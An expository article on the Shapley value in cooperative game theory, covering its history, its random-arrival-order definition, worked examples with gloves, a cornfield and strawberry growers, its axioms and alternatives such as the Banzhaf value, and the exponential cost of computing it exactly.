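# The Shapley value as an average over random arrival orders, and why computing it exactly takes exponential time

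## What does the Shapley value divide, and among whom?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among the people, firms or other parties who earned it together. Each receives the average of what they add when the group assembles one member at a time in a random order. The rule belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by agreement and how their members might share the proceeds. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1923–2016) devised it in the early 1950s and proved that no other rule meets a short list of fairness conditions. Krell's *The Work*, a set of summaries by a former colleague of Shapley's, lists later applications, including aircraft landing fees, the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the balance of control among a company's stockholders.

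Game theory was still young when Shapley introduced the value. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, dates the field's official birth to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Shapley took a job at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, where a group of employees had begun meeting to discuss the book. He then went to Princeton for a doctorate under Albert Tucker and spent his summers back at RAND, according to Malkevitch, in *Theoretical Mathematics Finds Use in Economics*. The value first appeared in an 18-page RAND memorandum, Shapley (1951), *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*. Krell describes one table in it that starts with a narrow class of three-person games and ends with three-person games in general. Many accounts date the value to 1953 because the published paper, "A Value for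 n-Person Games", came out that year, as did Shapley's dissertation. Shapley's motive came partly from the theory itself. Players are supposed to be able to put a number on any prospect they might face, and having to play a game is a prospect, so a game ought to have a value to each player before it starts. Shapley won his share of the 2012 Nobel prize for his work with David Gale on stable matching, not for the value, according to *Lloyd Shapley*, an obituary by his co-winner, Roth (2016).

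### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game has a set N of n players, who may be people, companies, political parties or towns that share a pipeline. Any subset of the players is a coalition, including the empty set and N itself. The game assigns each coalition S a number v(S), called its worth, which is the amount S can earn by itself. The empty coalition has worth 0.

The game specifies nothing else, such as who moves first, what the players know or who can communicate with whom. Serrano explains that non-cooperative game theory, which models individual moves, can represent such details closely, but its predictions may then depend on them. The cooperative approach leaves them out to look for conclusions that hold whatever the details are.

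The following game has three players, A, B and C, and later calculations will reuse it. Its values can be read as thousands of dollars.

| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 12 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 36 |

Alone, A makes 12, B makes 6 and C makes nothing. Any two of them make more together than separately, and all three together make 36. The problem is how to split the 36 among them.

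In this example the worths are given. In an application we have to derive them from the facts, as Shapley (1967) does for some small economies in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. In one, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are landless peasants. A coalition of the landlord and k peasants is worth f(k), the value of the crop that k labourers can raise. A coalition of peasants alone is worth nothing. In another, each player holds one glove, left or right, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. A coalition with five right gloves and two left ones is worth two dollars, because nobody buys the three unmatched gloves.

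Shapley interprets v(S) as the amount the coalition S can guarantee itself, whatever the other players do. This measure is pessimistic because it assumes that the outsiders hurt the coalition as much as they can. He adds the condition that they must be able to do so at almost no loss to themselves. A rival who could hurt the coalition only by selling at a ruinous loss may well decide not to, and then v(S) is too low.

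He also assumes that the players have money or something that works like it. A single number describes what a coalition can do only if its members can divide that amount however they like and a dollar counts the same for each of them. Game theorists call this transferable utility. Without it, as Serrano explains, one must describe each coalition by a set of feasible payoffs, each with a separate entry for every member. The assumption fails when parties pass a health-care law together, in Malkevitch's example, because they cannot divide the credit among themselves. It can also fail because the same sum can matter more to a poor player than to a rich one. Shapley thought that many economic situations met both conditions "at least to a first approximation". This seems true of the cases where people use the value, since they are nearly always dividing a sum of money or a cost.

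### What a player adds

The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S that does not include i is the worth of S with i added, minus the worth of S. In the three-player game, each player can join four coalitions, so there are twelve marginal contributions.

| Player | Joins nobody | Joins one other player | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 (B) or 18 (C) | 24 |
| B | 6 | 12 (A) or 12 (C) | 18 |
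| C | 0 | 6 (A) or 6 (B) | 12 |

The 24 in the first row, for instance, is 36 minus the 12 that B and C can make without A. C earns nothing alone but adds 12 to what A and B earn together, so C's contribution depends on which players it joins. The same holds in the glove market, where a right glove adds a dollar to a coalition with a spare left glove and nothing to any other.

In this game, every player adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. In other games, players who join later add less. The obvious ways of sharing have problems in both kinds of game.

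### Splitting the 36

An equal split gives each player 12, which A could have made alone, so all the gain from working together goes to B and C. An equal split also doesn't depend on what players could make alone or in smaller groups, so each would still get 12 if A could make 30 alone.

Giving each player their last-in contribution, meaning what they add when everyone else is already there, can hand out more than the group has. Here A would get 24, B 18 and C 12, which sum to 54, but the group has only 36. People often argue for a raise this way, by pointing to what the group would lose if they left.

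Last-in pay overspends because it counts the extra earnings of each pair twice. Any two of the players earn 6 more together than separately (A and B, for example, earn 24 together but 12 and 6 alone). The total of 36 consists of the 18 that the players could earn separately and an extra 6 for each of the three pairs. The extra 6 from A and B disappears if either of them leaves, so last-in pay gives it to both. The same happens with every pair, so the payments exceed the total by 18. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a more extreme example, a group that earns 1 if every member takes part and 0 otherwise. Each member's last-in contribution is 1, because the group earns nothing without them, so a group of ten would pay out 10 in total while earning only 1.

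Scaling the payments down to fit the total works well enough in the three-player game, where the shares come to 16, 12 and 8, but it doesn't work in every game. Malkevitch describes one in which any two of three people can collect $100 and all three together also collect $100. Whoever comes last adds nothing, so all three last-in contributions are zero, and no scaling can make them add up to $100.

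Paying each player what they could earn alone distributes too little. In the three-player game, the payments are 12, 6 and 0, which add up to 18 and leave half of the group's total undistributed.

Last-in pay is the competitive wage in economics. Shapley makes the comparison in the example of the landlord's cornfield, where under pure competition each labourer receives what one more labourer adds at full production. The payments add up to the value of the crop because the landlord is not paid by the same rule and keeps what is left after wages. A general game has no player who takes the remainder. Even in the cornfield, the arrangement fails if each additional labourer adds more than the one before, because the wages alone then exceed the value of the crop.

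Another well-known approach looks for stable divisions. The core of a game is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving and dividing its own worth. In the three-player game B and C can make 12 without A, so a division in the core has to leave them at least 12 between them, and A can get at most 24. By the same reasoning B can get at most 18 and C at most 12. These maximums equal the players' last-in contributions. Any one player can receive their maximum, but all three cannot do so at once. The core contains many divisions, including the equal split and one that gives A 24, B 12 and C nothing. In Malkevitch's $100 game the core is empty because, however the three divide the money, some pair receives less than the $100 it could take by itself, so the bargaining may never end. If the three together could collect $150, then $50 each would be stable.

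The core may contain many possible divisions or none, whereas the Shapley value gives exactly one payment per player in every game of this kind. Serrano presents the core mainly as a prediction about which agreements will hold, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation that players who contribute more to their groups should receive more. He adds that authors disagree about this classification.

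### Counting the steps

With three players, a division rule can be worked out by hand. Whether it remains usable with thirty or sixty depends on how fast the work grows. Computer scientists measure this by counting elementary steps, such as adding two numbers or looking one up, as the number of players, n, increases. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n³, bounds the number of steps. It is exponential if each additional player multiplies the steps by some factor, as in 2ⁿ, where the factor is two.

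| Players, n | n³ | 2ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

A machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes the steps in the last column for thirty players in about a second. For sixty players it needs more than 36 years, while n³ steps take it a fraction of a millisecond. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more players in the same time.

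The last column shows 2ⁿ − 1 because that is how many worths it takes to specify a game with n players. Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and all except the empty one need a worth. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, therefore treats a game as a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. In a general game, no entry in the list follows from the others. For example, raising the worth of B and C from 12 to 15 and leaving the other six worths unchanged gives another valid game. With sixty players, the list is too long to write down, even before anyone calculates a division.

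Whether the computation takes exponential time therefore depends on what the time is measured against. Narahari writes that computing the Shapley value is hard and that "clearly it has exponential time complexity", as one would expect when time is measured against the number of players. Computer science usually measures time against the length of the input instead. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. If the input is the full list of worths, its length is already exponential in the number of players, so a program that reads each entry once counts as fast, although it may take decades.

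The complaint is stronger when the game has a short description. Two whole numbers, the count of left gloves and the count of right ones, describe a glove market with a hundred traders. That market has about 10³⁰ coalitions, far too many for a method to visit them all. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, applied this way of judging methods to the division rules of cooperative game theory. According to *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), they argued that realistic decision-makers have limited resources for reasoning, so how hard a solution is to compute affects whether anyone could act on it.

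## How does a random order of arrival give each player a share?

Last-in pay overspends because it treats every player as the last to arrive, and only one player can be last. The Shapley value instead has the players arrive one at a time, and each collects whatever their arrival adds to the worth of the group already there. A single order favours some players over others, so the rule pays each player their average over all possible orders.

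An arrival order is one such sequence. Three players can arrive in six orders, because any of the three can come first, either of the other two can come second, and the last place goes to whoever is left. With n players the number of orders is n! (read "n factorial"), which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The players who come before player i in an order π are i's predecessors, and Pᵢ(π) is the set of them. In the order C, B, A, for instance, A's predecessors are B and C, and C has none. The share of player i, written φᵢ, is

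φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ], summed over all n! orders π.

The bracket is player i's marginal contribution to the players who arrived before i, and φᵢ is the average of this contribution over all orders. This formula is the permutation form of the value, where a permutation is an ordering of the players.

In the 1967 paper on the cornfield and the gloves, Shapley states the same definition in terms of probability. The players are "arranged in a random order, with all orderings equally likely", and Pᵢ is the random set of players who come before i. The value is then φᵢ = E[ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ], where E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each order has probability 1/n!, so the two formulas give the same number.

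### The six orders of the three-player game

In the three-player game, A, B and C make 12, 6 and 0 alone. The pairs AB, AC and BC make 24, 18 and 12, and all three players together make 36.

| Arrival order | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
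| C, B, A | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Sum | 108 | 72 | 36 | 216 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 |

In the row for the order B, C, A, player B comes first and adds 6. C then raises the worth from 6 to 12, adding 6, and A raises it from 12 to 36, adding 24. The other rows work the same way, and the averages in the bottom row are the Shapley value of the game: 18 for A, 12 for B and 6 for C.

Every row adds up to 36, the worth of the full group. In the order B, C, A, the three contributions are v(B) − 0, v(B and C) − v(B), and v(A, B and C) − v(B and C). When we add them, v(B) and v(B and C) cancel, leaving only v(A, B and C). This is called a telescoping sum. The same cancellation happens in any game, in any order and with any number of players, even if some arrivals lower the worth, because the worth after one arrival is also the worth before the next. Since the contributions in each order add up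 to v(N), the players' average contributions do too, and the payments don't need scaling afterwards.

A shorter argument gives the same averages. Each pair earns an extra 6 by working together, and in any order the second of the two to arrive collects it. A arrives after B in half of the orders, so A and B each collect 3 on average from their pair. A's share is therefore the 12 that A makes alone, plus 3 from the pair with B and 3 from the pair with C.

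### Expected value and spread

Suppose someone draws one order at random. A's contribution is then a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on the draw. A comes first, second or third with probability one third each, and adds 12, 18 or 24 accordingly. A's Shapley value is the expected value, or mean, of this random variable, which is 18. A single draw need not produce that value. A adds exactly 18 in only two of the six orders, and no row of the table contains the division 18, 12 and 6.

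A player's value can be an amount that the player never adds in any order. In Malkevitch's $100 game, any two of the three people can collect the whole sum, so the second person to arrive adds $100 and the other two add nothing. Each person comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of one third of $100, or about $33.33. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, solves the same game as a majority vote among three people with a prize of 1, and each voter's value is one third.

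The Shapley value is a mean, so it doesn't show how much a player's contributions vary. Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposed reporting their standard deviation as well. This is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and for A it is √24, or about 4.9. B's contributions run from 6 to 18 and C's from 0 to 12, with the same standard deviation as A's, so by this measure all three players face the same uncertainty from the arrival order.

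Players with equal Shapley values can differ in how much their contributions vary with the order of arrival. Kargin constructs a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 can make 0, 3 and 6 alone. Players 1 and 2 together make 24, players 1 and 3 make 21, players 2 and 3 make 18, and all three make 60. Each player's Shapley value is 20. But depending on the order, player 1 adds between 0 and 42, while player 3 adds between 6 and 36. The standard deviations of their contributions are about 17.3 for player 1, 15.2 for player 2 and 12.4 for player 3.

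The players' contributions add up to the same total in every order, which limits how much their standard deviations can differ. With two players, the standard deviations are always equal, because a change of order that raises one player's contribution lowers the other's by the same amount. With more players they can differ, but one player's contribution cannot vary while everyone else's stays constant, because the total would then vary too.

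As the number of players grows, the spread of a player's contributions across arrival orders can grow or shrink. Kargin considers a vote among an odd number N of players, in which any majority earns N. The value is 1 for each player, and the standard deviation is about √N. With 101 voters, the 51st to arrive adds 101 and everyone else adds nothing, so a given player has one chance in 101 of adding anything, and the standard deviation is 10. Kargin also considers an economy in which K factory owners and L workers produce √(K × L) units. The spread shrinks towards zero as this economy grows, because nearly every large random group contains owners and workers in about the same proportion as the whole population, so a worker adds nearly the same amount to each group.

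The spread is harder to interpret when nobody is bargaining. Kargin discusses a study by Gefeller and Land that divides responsibility for heart attacks among smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol level. When all four factors are absent, the incidence is 77 percent lower than in the population at large. The risk factors are the players, and the Shapley value attributes about 41 of the 77 points to LDL cholesterol, 21 to smoking and roughly 8 and 7 to the other two. Kargin computes the standard deviations, applies an ordinary significance test, and concludes that only LDL and smoking have significant effects. This step seems doubtful, because the standard deviation measures how much a factor's contribution depends on which other factors come before it in the order. It would be the same if the researchers had measured every incidence rate perfectly, so it cannot show whether they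 had enough patients.

The spread matters more directly to a player who faces the draw. According to Kargin, Alvin Roth pointed out in 1977 that the value is enough for a decision only if the player is neutral towards what Roth called strategic risk. This is uncertainty about how the dealings among the players will turn out, as opposed to the risk in an ordinary lottery. In the game above, a player who dislikes this uncertainty would prefer player 3's position to player 1's, though both are worth 20.

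### Shapley's bargaining story

Shapley's 1953 paper, "A Value for n-Person Games", derives the value from general conditions and ends with a bargaining procedure that has the same expected outcome. The players agree to form a coalition of everyone, which starts with one member and adds the others one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each player, on joining, demands the amount they add to the coalition's worth, and the coalition promises to pay it. When everyone has joined, the group plays the game as well as it can and earns v(N). This is exactly enough to keep all the promises, because the promised amounts are the successive increases in the coalition's worth from zero to v(N).

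Faigle and Grabisch (2012), in *Values for Markovian Coalition Processes*, retell the story of random arrival with players who enter an empty room one by one, which is how many people now learn it. They also question why players must enter one at a time and never leave, and they define other values for processes without these restrictions.

The Shapley value is what a player can expect on average before the order is drawn. For A this is 18. After the draw, A is promised 12, 18 or 24, and C may be promised nothing, so the procedure relies on the players to accept the result. In the three-player game they have little reason to break away, because in every row of the table each player and each pair receives at least what they could make on their own. In the $100 game they do have a reason. If the order is A, B, C, then B is promised the whole $100, but A and C could leave together and collect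 $100 themselves. Shapley's procedure needs binding promises in a game like this, and the story includes no reason why the players would have agreed to it.

Later economists looked for bargaining in which nobody has to consent to such a lottery. Kargin traces their work back to a model by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two impatient players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's offer. Chance decides who proposes first. The first proposer gets the larger part, but before the draw each player's expected share is one half. Gul (1989) studied many agents who bargain over combining the resources they each hold, and proved that in equilibria where no potential gain goes to waste, the payoffs approach the Shapley values as the time between rounds shrinks to zero. In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) found another procedure, for any number of participants,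 that also produces the Shapley value when utility is transferable.

Kargin notes that in many models of this type, a player's actual payoff is a weighted average of the Shapley value and the player's marginal contribution to a random coalition. The weight on the marginal contribution depends on how impatient the players are. If that weight were one tenth, A would get between 17.4 and 18.6, compared with between 12 and 24 under Shapley's 1953 procedure. So chance may matter much less in these models, even though the mean payoff is the same.

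### Gloves and the cornfield

A table like the one above would need 3,628,800 rows for ten players. In some games, though, we can find each player's share without a table by imagining the players arriving in random order.

In the glove market, where a pair sells for a dollar, suppose one player holds a right glove and two others each hold a left one. The holder of the right glove adds the dollar unless they arrive first, when there is no left glove to match. They arrive first with probability 1/3, so their value is 2/3. The two left-glove holders are interchangeable, so each gets half of the remaining 1/3, or 1/6. Counting orders gives the same answer, since a left-glove holder adds a dollar only by arriving after the right glove and before the other left one, which happens in one order out of six.

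The same reasoning works for one right glove against any number m of left gloves. The right-glove holder arrives first with probability 1/(m + 1), and so gets m/(m + 1) of the dollar. Against eight left gloves the share is 8/9, and each left-glove holder gets 1/72. The nine players can arrive in 362,880 orders, but the right-glove holder's contribution depends only on whether that player arrives first.

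Shapley applies the same method to the landlord's cornfield. Suppose there are three peasants, and that one, two or three of them working the field can raise crops worth 10, 16 or 18. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or fourth, and adds 0, 10, 16 or 18 respectively, so the landlord's value is the average, 11. The peasants are interchangeable and split the remaining 7, or about 2.33 each. Under pure competition each would earn 2, the amount the third peasant adds. If the crops are instead worth 2, 8 and 18, the landlord's value is 7 and each peasant's is about 3.67, which is less than the competitive wage of 10. The crop is not worth enough to pay all three peasants that wage.

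When both sides of the glove market have several members, one player's position no longer settles the matter. Shapley looks instead at who arrives last. Suppose r players hold right gloves and a smaller number, l, hold left ones, and let Φ(r, l) be the total that goes to the right-glove side. If the last to arrive holds a right glove, that player adds nothing, because right gloves are already in surplus. The right-glove side then gets what it would get in a market with r − 1 members on its side. If the last to arrive holds a left glove, that player adds a dollar and keeps it, and the right-glove side gets what it would get with l − 1 on the other side. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

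Φ(r, l) = r/(r + l) × Φ(r − 1, l) + l/(r + l) × Φ(r, l − 1).

The right-glove side gets nothing if there are no left gloves, and by symmetry it gets half the total, r/2, if there are equally many of each. For three right gloves against two left, we need Φ(2, 2), which is 1, and Φ(3, 1), which is 1/4 by the single-glove argument. So Φ(3, 2) is 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 1/4, or 0.70. Each of the three right-glove holders gets about 23 cents, and each of the two left-glove holders gets 65 cents. For sixty gloves against forty, the same rule needs fewer than 2,400 steps, although a hundred players can arrive in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders.

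Before applying the value to this type of market, Shapley (1958) studied it in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*, where a coalition's worth is proportional to the number of its buyers or sellers, whichever is smaller. The value favours the side with fewer members, but less strongly than competition would. In a competitive market, the price of a glove in oversupply falls to zero. Likewise, with one right glove and two left, the only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the right-glove holder. The Shapley value lies outside the core because the right-glove holder and either left-glove holder receive 5/6 between them but could make a full dollar on their own.

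Shapley defends the payment to the larger side as a measure of its bargaining power. Suppose eleven people each own a right glove and ten each own a left one. If two right-glove owners withdrew, nine right gloves would remain for ten left ones, so left gloves would be in surplus. Withdrawing would be wasteful because the market would lose one pair, but the threat is credible enough that it might raise the price of right gloves.

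As the market grows, the Shapley value approaches the competitive outcome, in which the smaller side gets everything. In Shapley's table of values, a member of the smaller side gets 66.7 cents when that side has one glove and the other has two, 73.3 cents when they have two and four, and 80.2 cents when they have four and eight. A member of the larger side gets 16.7, 13.3 and 9.9 cents in the same three markets.

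## Why should every order of arrival count equally?

The permutation form gives all n! arrival orders the same weight. Shapley derived this from his fairness conditions, called axioms, rather than assuming it, so the case for equal weights depends on those axioms.

### Four axioms

Modern accounts usually state four axioms. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires equal payments for any two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity concerns two games v and w with the same players, and the game v + w in which each coalition earns the sum of what it earns in v and in w. It requires each player's payment in v + w to be the sum of their payments in v and w.

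Shapley's own list had only three axioms. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives this list, in which one axiom covers both efficiency and null players. Under that axiom, if the players outside a coalition T never affect any coalition's worth, the members of T must share exactly v(T).

Additivity is the least familiar of the four axioms. Suppose the same three people run a café and a bookshop that have no effect on each other's profits. Under an additive rule, each person receives the same total whether they divide the profits of each business separately or pool them first. Narahari explains the axiom with a cricket match in which the worth of each coalition depends on who wins the toss. A player's average payment over the two possible games must equal the player's payment in the game formed by averaging their worths.

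The average over arrival orders satisfies all four axioms. In any single order, the contributions add up to v(N), a null player contributes zero, and a player's contribution in v + w is the sum of their contributions in v and w. These properties still hold after averaging, however the orders are weighted. Symmetry can fail in a single order, which may treat interchangeable players very unequally. In Malkevitch's $100 game, any two of three people can collect the whole sum, so all three are interchangeable, but the second to arrive gets everything.

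Averaging removes the inequality between two interchangeable players, i and j. We can pair each order with the one in which i and j swap places. Whatever i adds in one order, j adds in the other, so if the two orders have the same weight, i and j end up with the same average. Equal weights matter for only one of the four axioms, symmetry.

### Breaking a game into unanimity games

To show that no other rule satisfies the axioms, we take a game apart into pieces so simple that the axioms determine the payments in each one. The pieces are unanimity games. For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T gives a worth of 1 to every coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other. Any game v is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number c_T, so that

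v(S) = Σ c_T, summed over all non-empty T contained in S.

We can find the coefficients by starting with single players and working up to larger coalitions:

c_T = v(T) − Σ c_U, summed over all non-empty U contained in T but smaller than T.

The coefficient c_T is the part of T's worth that the smaller groups inside T do not account for. This procedure always gives exactly one answer, because each step fixes one new coefficient. Malawski (2008), in *Wartość Shapleya*, a Polish survey of the value, credits the formula to John Harsanyi, who called the coefficients dividends in 1959.

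We can try it on Malawski's example of three strawberry growers. A and B have each picked 300 punnets and C has picked 250. A can sell any number from a stall on a busy road at 3 złoty each, while B gets only 2 złoty on a side road. C owns a van and can take everyone's strawberries to town, where a punnet sells for 4 złoty, but the trip costs 200 złoty.

| Coalition | Worth (złoty) | Coefficient |
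|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 |
| B | 600 | 600 |
| C | 800 | 800 |
| A and B | 1,800 | 300 |
| A and C | 2,000 | 300 |
| B and C | 2,000 | 600 |
| A, B and C | 3,200 | −300 |

A and B earn 300 more together than separately, because B's strawberries sell for one złoty more at A's stall. The last coefficient is negative because the growers can sell each punnet only once. When C joins them, B's crop goes to town in the van, so A and B lose the 300 gain from the stall.

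Now consider a game made of a single piece, c_T × u_T. The players outside T add nothing to any coalition, so they receive nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts, which by efficiency add up to c_T. Each member therefore gets c_T/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T. Additivity then gives the payments in the whole game:

φᵢ = Σ c_T / |T|, summed over all coalitions T that contain i.

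The axioms leave no choice at any step, so at most one rule can satisfy them all. The average over arrival orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does. Among the strawberry growers, A gets 900 + 300/2 + 300/2 − 300/3 = 1,100 złoty, B gets 950 and C gets 1,150. Malawski finds the same amounts by averaging over the six arrival orders.

We can also get the fraction 1/|T| from the arrival story. In the unanimity game on T, the worth jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of T arrives. If all orders are equally likely, each member of T arrives last with probability 1/|T|.

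### Unequal weights on the orders

A random-order value assigns a probability to every arrival order, so some orders can be more likely than others, and gives each player their expected contribution. Khmelnitskaya (1999) studies these values in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* and credits them to Robert Weber. Every random-order value is efficient and additive and gives null players nothing, because these properties hold in each order separately.

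A rule that weights the orders unequally can fail symmetry, however. In the $100 game, suppose that C always arrives last and that A and B are equally likely to come first. Then A and B expect $50 each and C gets nothing, although the worths are the same for all three. An unequal rule may be sensible if the players differ in ways that the worths leave out, for example if one represents a large city and another a village. Shapley introduced a family of weighted values for such differences.

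With three players, symmetry in every game forces the six orders to have equal weights. A arrives when only B is present in just one order, B, A, C, so the weight of that order must equal the probability of this under the Shapley value, which is 1/6. The same argument applies to the other orders.

Equal weights are the simplest way to obtain the Shapley value, but with four or more players they are not the only way. With four players, for example, we can double the weight of the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3, and give no weight to 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Each player still has the same chance of arriving right after any particular group, so the payments are unchanged in every game.

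### Counting every coalition equally

The Banzhaf value ignores the orders and averages a player's contributions with equal weight on every coalition the player could join. It is named after John Banzhaf, who analysed the US Electoral College in 1968. With n players, each one can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so each contribution has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

In the unanimity game on three players, A adds 1 to the coalition of B and C and nothing to the other three coalitions it could join. The Banzhaf value therefore gives each player 1/4, leaving a quarter of the worth undistributed. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3, the chance of arriving last. In the $100 game, the Banzhaf value distributes too much. Each person adds $100 to two of the four coalitions they could join, so each receives $50, for a total of $150. Of the four axioms, the Banzhaf value fails only efficiency.

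Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, explains the difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values as a difference in players' beliefs. Everyone except player i is placed at random on a line from 0 to 1, and i joins the players to the left of i's own position. If i considers every position on the line equally likely, i's expected contribution is the Shapley value. If i expects to be exactly in the middle, which cannot be true of every player, each other player is equally likely to be to the left or to the right. Every coalition of the other players is then equally likely, and i's expected contribution is the Banzhaf value.

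Among all rules of this kind, in which every player uses the same distribution for their own position, Weber finds that only the Shapley value always gives players values that add up to 1 in games where a coalition either wins or loses. Any other distribution makes some position, a fraction x of the way through the order, more likely than it would be under equal chances. In a vote among many people that needs just over a fraction x of them to win, each voter overestimates their chance of casting the deciding vote, so the values add up to more than 1.

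People who use the Banzhaf value usually rescale it to add up to 1. Weber objects that this adds together the beliefs of different people, and gives an example of the strange results. Three large players have 40, 30 and 20 votes, many small voters share 10, and a proposal needs 55. As the number of small voters grows, the large players' rescaled shares fall toward zero. But if the largest player gives a tiny fraction of a vote to the small voters, each large player's share approaches one third. Before the gift, 30 plus 20 plus half of the small voters' 10 votes makes exactly 55, so a small voter who expects to be in the middle of the small voters also expects to be decisive.

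Efficiency matters less when there is no total to divide. For example, the unscaled Banzhaf value measures how often a single voter could change the result if everyone else votes at random, and these values don't need to add up to a fixed total.

### Doing without additivity

Additivity is harder to defend than the other axioms. Hart notes in *Classical Cooperative Theory II* that game theorists regard it as a strong assumption. A player who might face either of two games could prefer to accept less in one in exchange for more in the other, but an additive rule doesn't allow the payments in one game to depend on the other.

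Without additivity, other rules become possible. The proportional Shapley value splits each coefficient c_T in proportion to what the members of T can earn alone, whereas the ordinary value splits it equally. For the strawberry growers, it pays about 1,121 złoty to A, 899 to B and 1,180 to C. The proportional rule is efficient, treats interchangeable players alike and gives null players nothing. It is more than a mathematical curiosity, since proportional sharing is common in business.

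H. Peyton Young gave a different reason to prefer the Shapley value. His theorem first appeared in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) and was published in 1985. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with a single condition. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payment must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three requirements.

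The proof uses only one consequence of this condition, that a player whose contribution to each coalition is the same in two games receives the same payment in both. This implies the null player axiom. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, everyone gets zero by symmetry and efficiency. A null player in any other game also contributes zero to every coalition, so gets the same payment of zero.

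We can then build up the result one unanimity game at a time. For example, suppose A and B earn 1 together, B and C earn 1 together, all three earn 2, and other coalitions earn nothing. This game is the sum of the unanimity games on {A, B} and {B, C}. Removing the second game doesn't change what A adds to any coalition, so A's payment is the same as in the first game alone, which is 1/2. C gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. By efficiency, the payments sum to 2, so B gets 1, which is B's Shapley value.

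In a larger game, the same step handles every player who is missing from at least one piece. Any other players belong to every piece and are interchangeable, so they divide the remainder equally. Young's own proof is longer because he allows only games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, and removing a piece can break that requirement.

Young thought his condition "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself", dummy being another name for a null player, but it rules out the proportional rule. Suppose B's own crop becomes worth 100 złoty more in every coalition that includes B, so that B alone earns 700. A adds as much to every coalition as before, but A's proportional payment drops from about 1,121 to 1,115 because B gets a larger share of their joint gains. Under the Shapley value A still gets 1,100. Whether A should lose money when B does better is a question about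 fairness, but it's more concrete than whether payments should add up across games.

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, found it surprising that additivity follows from Young's conditions, observed that the proof depends heavily on symmetry, and suggested studying what happens without it. Khmelnitskaya later settled the question for three or more players. She replaced symmetry with the requirements that null players get nothing and that a player never loses when only the coalitions containing that player become worth more. Together with efficiency and dependence on marginal contributions, these conditions lead to exactly the random-order values. So averaging over arrival orders follows even without assuming additivity, and symmetry singles out the Shapley value among these values.

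The result fails with two players. For example, one player could always take the smaller of their two possible contributions and the other the larger. These amounts still add up to the total, but no fixed probabilities over the two arrival orders produce them in every game.

In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) shows that the axioms, including additivity, determine the value of a game v even if they hold only for games built by adding and subtracting v's subgames. A subgame is the game that some of v's players could play among themselves. A person can therefore accept the result for v without deciding how to combine unrelated games.

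Hart's lecture traces another characterisation to Roger Myerson. It requires efficiency and that, for any two players, each loses the same amount if the other leaves. It uses neither additivity nor arrival orders. In the three-player game where A, B and C have Shapley values of 18, 12 and 6, A and B would divide 24 if C left, and A would get 15, a loss of 3. If A left, B and C would divide 12, and C would get 3, also a loss of 3. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule that makes these losses equal in every game and its subgames.

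### Nobody arrives in a random order

The axioms justify the average without assuming that players arrive in random order. The assumption still matters to people who interpret the value as a forecast of what players will get. Faigle and Grabisch ask why the calculation should include every order and why the process should end with everyone in one coalition.

An example from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz shows what may go wrong. One trader has almost a whole left glove and another almost a whole right one, and each wants a matched pair. A third, a leather dealer, has only scraps of both and values gloves as leather. The first two can make nearly 1 together. The dealer makes almost nothing alone but can make about 1/2 with either of the others, and all three together make 1. The Shapley value gives about 5/12 to each glove trader and 1/6 to the dealer.

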